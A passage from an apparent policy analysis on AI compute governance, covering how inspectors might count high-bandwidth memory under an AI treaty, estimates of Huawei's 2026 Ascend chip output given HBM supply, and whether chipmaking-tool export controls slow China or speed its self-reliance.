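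Those counts would have to happen inside the factories. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to AMC Insights (2026). Watching the gate would not be enough for memory, because the memory for 100,000 AI chips would take up less than a tenth of a cubic metre before packing. Inspectors would need access to the testing line, or tamper-resistant equipment to count stacks there.

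### Objections to counting memory

A count of new production would miss hardware that already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which public sources trace 15.7 million to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but might leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the hidden cluster. There may also be loose memory, such as any left from the stacks Chinese companies stockpiled before the US controls took effect.

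*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to register their clusters and requires updates at least every 90 days. A census for this purpose would also have to include unused HBM. Even then, for the first few years, uncertainty about existing stocks would probably exceed any error in counting new production. That uncertainty would shrink as old chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

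The training limits that an agreement would enforce also leave out memory. MIRI's draft and the EU's AI Act both define their limits by number of operations, and a country's stock of HBM does not show how many operations it has carried out. Scher and colleagues themselves consider memory less important than computing speed. But counting memory does help inspectors with what Parshall calls completeness (finding all the chips), though not with correctness (checking that operators use them as declared).

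For the second, inspectors would need other methods, such as monitoring power use or rerunning some of the declared work. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that uranium enrichment leaves physical evidence, while computations do not. Illegal training could therefore take place in a declared data centre even if inspectors had a perfect count of memory. Memory would be more directly relevant to an agreement that limited the use of finished models, since serving many users takes a lot of memory.

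Some HBM is used for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI, such as scientific computing and networking equipment. In 2025 nearly a tenth of the supply by value went to customers other than the four large American designers, although some of those other customers also make AI chips. A tenth of the production in the example would be 10 million stacks, which is too many to ignore, so every buyer of HBM would have to report how it used the memory. This seems manageable because HBM has few direct buyers, but a similar rule for ordinary DRAM would affect the makers of almost every electronic product.

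Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Memory makers do not consistently publish even their HBM revenue, and inspectors would learn their output, their customers and how much they scrap. Scrap figures are especially valuable to competitors because they show how well a production process works, but inspectors need exact figures to account for all the memory produced. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of regulating computing power. An inspectorate could keep company figures confidential and tell governments only how much memory is unaccounted for. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would still have to trust inspectors from a coalition that included China, whose own memory makers would benefit from a leak.

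China would have its own reason for distrust, because safety monitoring could look like disguised American trade policy. Washington could use accurate figures for CXMT's HBM production to judge how well its export controls were working and decide which tools to restrict next. Al Ramiah and colleagues list export controls among the uses of their proposed registry. Giving China equal access would help. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah while the Americans were at Votkinsk, and an HBM agreement could put Chinese inspectors in Micron's factories on the same terms.

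MIRI's draft would also require the United States to change its trade policy. Members could sell AI chips to one another by default, whereas Washington still refuses by default to license sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's B200. Sales of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a tool can produce chips for years after a country leaves the agreement. That rule is reasonable on safety grounds, but China depends on foreign tools far more than the United States and its allies depend on Chinese ones. Even if China could buy more American chips under the agreement, the United States could still block its purchases of the tools it needs to make its own.

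## How far memory limits China's output of AI chips

In 2026 Huawei probably had too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its processors, so memory was limiting how many AI chips it could make. Huawei responded by building about half of its chips with slower memory instead of HBM, which means the shortage also affects how well its chips perform.

### The February 2026 estimate

Grunewald and Akula, writing in AI Frontiers, estimated that China's stockpile of 13 million Samsung stacks was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. They also guessed that Chinese manufacturers would make 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so one formula should produce both figures:

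chips = stacks ÷ 8 × share of packaged chips that work

The 1.6 million figure leaves out the last term (13 million ÷ 8 = 1.625 million), while the 600,000 figure includes it at 70% (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500). At the same 70%, the stockpile would support about 1.14 million chips.

The second figure has a bigger problem because the article describes the 7 million units as dies, and each stack contains several dies. With eight dies per stack, 7 million dies would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips. Grunewald and Akula probably meant stacks, because 7 million stacks and their other assumptions give the figure they published.

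They called the 7 million their best guess and cited no source for it. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, which they thought would be enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. That estimate also leaves no room for failed packages.

| Memory | Stacks | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if 70% work |
|---|---|---|---|
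| Stockpile from before the controls | 13,000,000 | 1,625,000 | 1,137,500 |
| Chinese production in 2026, if the 7 million are stacks | 7,000,000 | 875,000 | 612,500 |
| Chinese production in 2026, if the 7 million are dies | 875,000 | 109,000 | 77,000 |
| CXMT's production in 2026, as forecast by Patel and colleagues | 2,000,000 | 250,000 | 175,000 |

The stockpile figures of 13 million stacks and 1.6 million chips both come from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, later attributed 11.4 million of the stacks to Samsung's direct sales and the rest to other suppliers and routes. Grunewald and Akula therefore give the correct total from the source but attribute too much of it to Samsung.

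Epoch AI also starts from 13 million, so all these estimates depend on one firm's count. Separately, Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei 910Cs and found older HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix. This confirms where the memory came from, but not how much Huawei had.

### What was left of the stockpile

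Huawei had used most of the stockpile by 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. If 80% of packages worked, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result depends heavily on the packaging yield. If the yield is 70%, the same method implies that the remaining memory is enough for only about 150,000 chips, because Huawei would have wasted more stacks in 2025 and would waste more of the remaining ones too.

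Memory may not have been the only limit in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make about 805,000 Ascend chips that year and thought it could have made 1,175,000 with enough HBM. If Huawei still had 2.8 million HBM stacks at the end of the year, either it was saving them or something else was holding back production.

### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

Chinese manufacturers almost certainly did not make 7 million HBM stacks in 2026. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, JHICC, was in the early stages of verification. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, citing a Korean newspaper, said CXMT was expected to start making HBM3 by the end of the year. Around mid-year, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited another Korean report that CXMT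 was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026.

The most detailed first-hand account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in the H200, to several Chinese chip designers. One of the two sources expected limited production to begin within two months. Only 20–30% of CXMT's output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

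The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported in August that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. That report also relied on two unnamed people, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). The August and October reports conflict on whether production had begun, unless the August report counted sample runs as production.

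EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported on 7 December that production was under way, but cited no source. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) had found that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume.

CXMT's 20–30% yield is the share of its memory that works when it leaves the production line, whereas the 70% in Grunewald and Akula's estimate is the share of AI chips that work after packaging.

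By a rough calculation, a wafer holds about 520 of CXMT's dies if they are about the size of Micron's HBM3E stack, or 121 square millimetres. That is enough for 65 stacks of eight. At a 25% yield, about 16 of those stacks would work, compared with 46 at SK Hynix's 70%. With the 25% yield, CXMT would get about 2 million good stacks a year from 10,000 wafers a month.

SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. At 30,000 wafers a month, even a 25% yield would give almost 6 million stacks a year. Grunewald and Akula's figure of 7 million may therefore be only a year or two too early. To use so many wafers for HBM, CXMT would have to give up very profitable sales of ordinary DRAM.

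CXMT may find it harder to keep up with newer generations of HBM. Zakaria (2025) judged in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that CXMT's existing DRAM process was good enough for HBM3. He expected CXMT to reach a slower version of HBM4 with the lithography machines it can get, but to struggle after that. Samsung and SK Hynix already mass-produce HBM4.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips, close to the number Huawei reportedly expected to ship. Epoch groups the chips by the type of memory they use, including LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones.

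| Chip | Memory | Number | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 4 TB/s |

The 950PRs make up half of the 1.5 million chips but supply only about 31% of the total memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that the chips together have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

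The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are hard to reconcile with the Reuters report. Epoch AI assumes four stacks per 950DT, so Huawei would need 960,000 good stacks, each delivering about 1 terabyte a second. Standard HBM3 has a maximum of 819 gigabytes a second, and in October CXMT had not begun even limited production of HBM3E. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would be about 1.26 million, of which only 510,000 would contain HBM.

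The estimate of smuggled memory is weak too. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and describes the result as speculative.

An earlier Particle.news report, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gave a lower 2026 target for Huawei of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. That would be enough for about 800,000 chips, because the 910C and the 950 each use two dies. The difference could reflect a change of plan, since Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 chips that do not need HBM.

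Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were probably right about chips with HBM. They also judged LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models, so they did not expect Huawei to use it on such a scale.

### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design, but has not said who makes it. Epoch AI doubts that the memory in the 950PR chip is HBM. The memory's bandwidth is half that of the 910C's, and in a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950DT's memory is fast enough to be HBM, and Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to supply much of it.

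Huawei may also be trying to make its own DRAM. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats claims that Huawei is building DRAM fabs with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei denies this.

Huawei's newest HBM design is more ambitious, with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, adds that the design has 4,096 data pins and five layers of silicon joined by hybrid bonding. Huawei plans to present it at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. A conference paper can show that a design works, but it is little evidence of how many stacks Huawei can make.

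Reports disagree about which HBM Huawei is using now. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese market note, says without citing sources that the 950 series already contains Huawei's own HBM and that the next model, the 960, will reach 9.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

Huawei's customers and others in its supply chain gave The Information a very different account. According to the summary of its report in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), the Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix told The Information that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies said they follow the export rules.

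The Information's sources are anonymous, but its account fits better with CXMT's low yields. Both reports could be partly true if Huawei has a working design but cannot get enough of it made.

### Processors and packaging

Huawei's first large supply of processors also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. TrendForce, citing CSIS, gives a lower figure of over 2 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, close to the 1.6 million that the HBM stockpile could have supplied. China can replace the processors more easily than the memory.

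SMIC can probably make enough processors. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C. If 30% of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 2.9 million 910Cs a year. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have three times that wafer capacity for advanced chips in 2026. Even with a 10% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for nearly a million 910Cs a year. However, SMIC does not publish its yields, and they may be lower on the newer process used for the 950.

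Beijing's priorities in trade talks also suggest that memory was scarcer. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

Less is known about packaging. In late 2024 Wang described China's advanced packaging capacity as limited, and was unsure how well companies such as JCET could join Chinese processors and HBM. Epoch AI regards packaging in general as one of China's strengths, but warns that its forecasts would be too high if packaging or processors ran short before memory.

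Poor packaging also makes the memory shortage worse. Raising the packaging yield from 70% to 80% would give Huawei 14% more chips from the same memory.

Prices are further evidence that memory is scarce. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

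The worldwide memory shortage explains only part of the increase. A 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 would cost roughly $860–1,580 at the prices TrendForce forecasts for 2027.

### Ways to make chips with less HBM

The table compares the maximum speed at which a model could generate a single reply with several kinds of memory. The model has 70 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, which take up 35 gigabytes.

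| Chip and memory | Bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, four stacks of newer HBM | 4 TB/s | 114 |
| Ascend 910C, eight stacks of HBM2E | 3.2 TB/s | 91 |
| Hypothetical chip with eight stacks of HBM2 | 2 TB/s | 59 |
| Ascend 950PR, probably with LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s | 46 |
| Nvidia H200, six stacks of HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 137 |

The 910C, which uses older HBM, needs twice as many stacks as the 950DT to reach 80% of its bandwidth. HBM2, which CXMT was already making in early 2026, would be slower still. A chip with eight stacks of HBM2 would have only slightly more bandwidth than the 950PR and would be much harder to package.

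**LPDDR and GDDR.** The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Lower bandwidth matters less for processing prompts (prefill) than for writing answers (decode), so a data centre can use 950PRs for prefill and keep its HBM chips for decode. GDDR could do the same job as LPDDR, and Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 already reaches 1.6 terabytes a second with GDDR.

This arrangement lets Huawei use its HBM where it helps most, but each additional 950PR helps less once there are too few HBM chips to handle decode. That shortage would come soonest with models that generate long answers.

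Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory, both with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version has eight dies per memory stack instead of twelve. That would save a third of the DRAM dies without reducing bandwidth, but the chip would have less room for large models and long conversations.

Some processors hold a model's weights in on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The American company Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes, so a 35-gigabyte model would need at least 153 chips. Cerebras fits 44 gigabytes on one processor, but that processor takes up a whole wafer. A Chinese company that copied either design would need far more of SMIC's capacity, and the supply of processors, rather than memory, could then limit output.

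Zakaria also lists high-bandwidth flash, magnetic memory and chips that calculate inside the memory. He considers all of them nowhere near adoption.

Linking more chips makes up for slow processors but does not save memory. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. CloudMatrix has a total memory bandwidth of about 1,230 terabytes a second, roughly twice the 576 of an Nvidia rack with Blackwell Ultra chips. But it needs 3,072 HBM stacks, while the Nvidia rack needs 576.

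Large systems also use more power and fail more often, and their chips have to exchange more data over slower links. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system. Epoch AI expects that system's performance to depend heavily on whether software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

### Imported and rented chips

Chinese AI companies can also avoid the shortage by using foreign chips, with no loss of performance. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in early November have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, and three-quarters of their memory bandwidth.

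Renting abroad also gives Chinese companies full performance, although the November 2026 rule makes it harder to rent large amounts at a single data centre.

### How the limit could change by 2028

Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a constraint as CXMT and XMC expand. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that by 2028 the ratio falls to 11. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

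Multiplying the two gives the overall gap in computing power, which falls from about 200 times (73 × 2.7) to about 100 times (11 × 9). Huawei would then gain more from better processors than it does now. With only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

The forecast depends heavily on CXMT's yields and on how many wafers it uses for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, although Cambricon, Alibaba and others will want more for their own chips.

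### Data that would settle the question

Huawei's inventories would be the most direct evidence of what limits its output. Large numbers of finished processors waiting for memory would show that HBM is the limit. If Huawei has HBM that it cannot use, the limit is more likely to be processors or packaging. Huawei's packaging yield would show how much memory it wastes in failed packages.

The most useful figure from CXMT and XMC would be the number of working stacks they ship each month, by generation. Wafer capacity alone is a poor guide, because the same wafers could produce almost three times as many working stacks at a 70% yield as at 25%. Shipments of about a million fast stacks in 2026 would support Epoch AI's estimate, while a few tens of thousands would mean that Huawei still relied almost entirely on foreign HBM.

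Teardowns of the 950PR, 950DT and 960DT could identify the type of memory and perhaps its maker. Investigators would need chips from several batches, since Huawei may use more than one supplier.

Prices are easier to observe than inventories. If HBM in China became much cheaper while Huawei's output stayed flat and demand for its chips remained strong, something other than memory would probably be limiting production.

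## Whether tool controls slow China's chipmakers or push them to self-reliance

Chinese fabs need foreign machines to make processors and HBM, so controls on tools should eventually limit how many AI chips China can produce. Supporters expect the controls to hold down output and yields for years. Critics argue that they create a protected market in which Chinese toolmakers catch up sooner.

Tool controls could both slow China's chipmakers and push them to self-reliance. SMIC might lose output in 2026 because it has to use a worse etching machine, while the Chinese company that built the machine learns enough from SMIC's engineers to make a good one by 2030. Controls slow chipmakers if China makes fewer chips than it would have with free access to foreign tools, and they push chipmakers to self-reliance if Chinese tools can replace foreign ones sooner than they could have without controls.

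If China became self-reliant sooner, it would not necessarily have more chips than unrestricted imports would have given it. The main harm to the United States would be lost sales and leverage.

### Signs of slower production

The best evidence that controls slow Chinese chipmakers comes from EUV lithography. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. SMIC has no EUV machines. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, SMIC was still at 7 nanometres and had apparently not reached a workable yield at 5 nanometres.

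The evidence is weaker for other tools. Greg Allen of CSIS said in December 2024 that a lack of equipment kept SMIC from making as many 7-nanometre chips as it wanted (Schneider, in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*). McGuire (2025), the former National Security Council official, told Congress that tool controls had slowed China but left large gaps. Low yields are hard to attribute to the controls. CXMT's poor results with HBM3E, for example, could come from inexperience as much as from worse machines.

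### Stockpiles

Chinese fabs bought heavily before each round of controls. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Schneider that China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from about 30% before October 2022 to as much as 49% at some companies. Allen estimated that Chinese customers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and ASML reported that these customers were struggling to install it as fast as it arrived.

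Chinese chipmakers also bought more advanced machines. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's own average price for non-EUV systems rose by only about 20% in that time, so most of the increase came from a shift to more advanced models. The trend peaked in late 2023 and levelled off in 2024, which suggests that the new Dutch and Japanese controls had some effect.

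Sales of less restricted machines stayed high. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems to China in 2024. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The fall could reflect tighter controls, but Allen had predicted a fall regardless of the rules, because customers had already bought so far ahead.

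Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that CXMT's equipment for HBM should last through 2026 or 2027. Its lithography machines may last longer. In a Russian news report from September, *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы*, Dexter (2026) says that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for the next three years, which would last them until about 2029.

Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so a rule that seems to have failed after two years may start to limit output after four. They also make it harder to test the claim that controls push China to self-reliance. Chinese fabs spent much of their equipment budgets on foreign machines, which suggests they still preferred those machines when they had a choice.

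### Etching, deposition and measurement

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2022. According to China's semiconductor industry association, domestic tools made up 35% of equipment at Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and about 10% in 2022.

That figure probably overstates their progress. The Korean news report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) gives a domestic share of 35% by installed machines but only 23% by sales value. If both figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. Chinese companies therefore seem to supply more of the simpler equipment, or to charge much less for similar equipment.

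The table compares the industry association's figures for the Chinese market with world market shares from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Polishing tools flatten the wafer between layers.

| Tool | Chinese firms' share in China, 2025 | Chinese firms' share worldwide, 2025 |
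|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | 10.2% (including cleaning) |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 9.8% |
| Polishing | No figure | 12.6% |
| Measurement | 25% | No figure |
| Lithography | 18% | 0.2% |

The two lithography figures cannot both be shares of sales value. If Chinese fabs buy about a third of the lithography equipment that foreign companies sell, a domestic share of 18% would give Chinese firms about 7% of the world market. The 18% is probably a share of the number of machines, and most of the Chinese-made ones are for older chips or packaging.

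According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chip production requires, though perhaps slower. AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Piotech raised its share of one type of deposition equipment on YMTC's production lines from 15% to 30%, TrendForce reports.

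YMTC wants domestic tools to make up 70% of its equipment, but it still needs foreign machines for its most advanced NAND, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

China is further behind in measurement tools. The domestic share has risen by about 10 percentage points since 2022, but in late 2024 Rhodium Group described China's leading inspection and measurement companies as in the very early stages of development. Their weakness affects other tools too, because engineers need accurate measurements to identify which machine is causing defects.

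Chinese industry leaders are less confident than one might expect from the sales figures. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the software company Empyrean jointly described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". In May, SMIC's founder Richard Chang and AMEC's chief executive Gerald Yin went on television to urge fabs to try more domestic tools on working production lines (Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*). Their appeal suggests that fabs were not already keen to use domestic tools.

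Competition is also reducing toolmakers' profits. Nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue by 14–49% in the first half of 2026, but *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that gross margins mostly did not keep up. A protected market has brought these companies customers, but low margins leave them less money for research unless the state makes up the difference.

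### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun making immersion DUV machines in very small numbers. Reports in July 2026 said that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company formed from engineering teams at SMEE and the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML ships about 130 a year. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines for testing, not for volume production.

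The design can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning. No one has published its speed or overlay accuracy. The Financial Times compared an earlier version, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to an ASML model from 2008.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. Late deliveries of Japanese components have limited production in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China is therefore still vulnerable to export controls when it builds its own machines, because allied governments could restrict the parts.

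China's work on EUV is much less advanced. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since early 2025 but has not printed a wafer. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines.

AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might have machines in large-scale commercial use. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype similar to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took another eight years to ship a model capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC began using immersion machines for such production three years later. Adding eight to 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method uses the time the whole industry took and the dates China's programmes began.

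| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, comparing machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| AI Futures Project, comparing industries | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No match for ASML's best machine this decade |
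| Beijing's target | No figure | First chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic |

The UBS forecast comes from TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a first chip or a pre-commercial machine can come many years before large-scale production. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019.

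Dates based on ASML's history could be too late, because Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take apart imported machines and have hired former ASML staff. They also have AI tools that ASML lacked, and AI Futures Project considers AI's effect a large source of uncertainty. But ASML could rely on world-leading suppliers such as Zeiss, while China has to develop many of its suppliers at the same time. The dates are therefore more useful for checking claims of an imminent breakthrough than for making a precise forecast.

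### Servicing and spare parts

A ban on servicing would test the two claims more quickly than a ban on sales, because it would affect machines already in use. Field engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full time in Chinese fabs, where they do preventive maintenance, recalibrate the machines and replace worn parts.

A DUV machine needs regular service, partly because its laser produces light in short pulses that gradually wear out the laser's parts. In 2017 Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary, said its earlier lasers for immersion machines needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy fab. A newer design extended this to 40 billion pulses, about ten months at the same rate of use.

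Some parts last longer. The 2018 paper *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* describes raising the life of the laser's chamber, where an electrical discharge in gas produces the light, from 60 to 70 billion pulses. At the rate Cymer gave, that is from about 15 months to 17 or 18. The life of the module that narrows the light to a precise wavelength rose from 60 billion pulses to 110 billion, or a little over two years.

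Given these intervals, some machines could plausibly fail within a year without servicing or parts. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of the year, and that this could leave at least some machines inoperable in 2025 (SemiWiki).

The Netherlands never imposed a general servicing ban, so the fact that the machines kept running in 2025 doesn't disprove the prediction. In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that allied parts and servicing were still helping to keep advanced Chinese fabs running.

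ChinaTalk doubts that a ban would stop the fabs. Most of the engineers who service foreign machines in China are Chinese, and many are subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, fabs could hire these engineers directly, perhaps at higher salaries. A few specialised jobs need engineers from abroad, but local staff could do most of the routine work.

Parts would be harder to replace, though Beijing RSLaser might supply substitute lasers and unauthorised companies already sell copies of many tool parts. Chinese fabs have also used outside engineers and grey-market parts to modify older ASML machines. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers under the MATCH Act's servicing clause. If ASML's machines failed, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

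US rules have barred American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, yet SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 and has since introduced a newer process. Losing American support did not shut SMIC down within a year. But this is only a partial test, because the American companies mainly make etching, deposition and measurement tools, for which SMIC could turn to Japanese or Chinese suppliers, and it has no comparable alternative to ASML.

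A ban might reduce yields long before it stopped any machines. A poorly calibrated lithography machine can keep running while its overlay worsens and it produces more defective chips. According to Rhodium Group, the United States is betting that yields will fall to critically low levels once foreign support ends. A fab could delay the decline by stocking spare parts. One spare laser chamber for each machine would last well over a year, although other parts might fail first.

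### What China would have done without the controls

Chinese progress since 2022 is not enough to show that the controls caused it, because Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before then. SMEE began work on DUV lithography in 2002 under a state research programme, and a second programme followed in 2008. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set a goal of building EUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also traces Beijing's prioritisation of lithography to plans that predate the US controls.

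These programmes had produced little by 2022. SMEE earned about $50 million from one DUV model in the early 2010s, then discontinued it for lack of interest. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs. Chinese toolmakers had state money but few customers willing to test their products, whereas ASML had developed its machines by working closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

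Controls helped create those customers. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei began supporting domestic toolmakers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei, was founded in 2021, and its offshoot Yuliangsheng in 2022. Huawei now finances lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into SMIC's fabs. This is the clearest evidence that controls push China's chipmakers to self-reliance, because Huawei had much less reason to do this while TSMC was making its chips.

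Chinese industry insiders told Yicai Global in November 2026 that controls had sped up the growth of domestic toolmakers (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). They know the industry well, but Chinese companies and officials benefit if Washington believes its controls have backfired.

Dohmen and Feldgoise found that in 2025 Chinese firms gained world market share in fabrication tools, especially ion implanters (up 2.8 percentage points) and deposition tools (up 2.4), but lost share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment. US controls cover fabrication much more heavily, so this pattern fits the claim that controls push China to self-reliance. But Beijing also puts more money into fabrication tools, and the boom in AI chips may have increased sales of packaging equipment outside China.

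China has made the least progress in lithography, which faces the strictest controls. A protected market seems to help most where Chinese companies can already make a usable product, as in etching and deposition.

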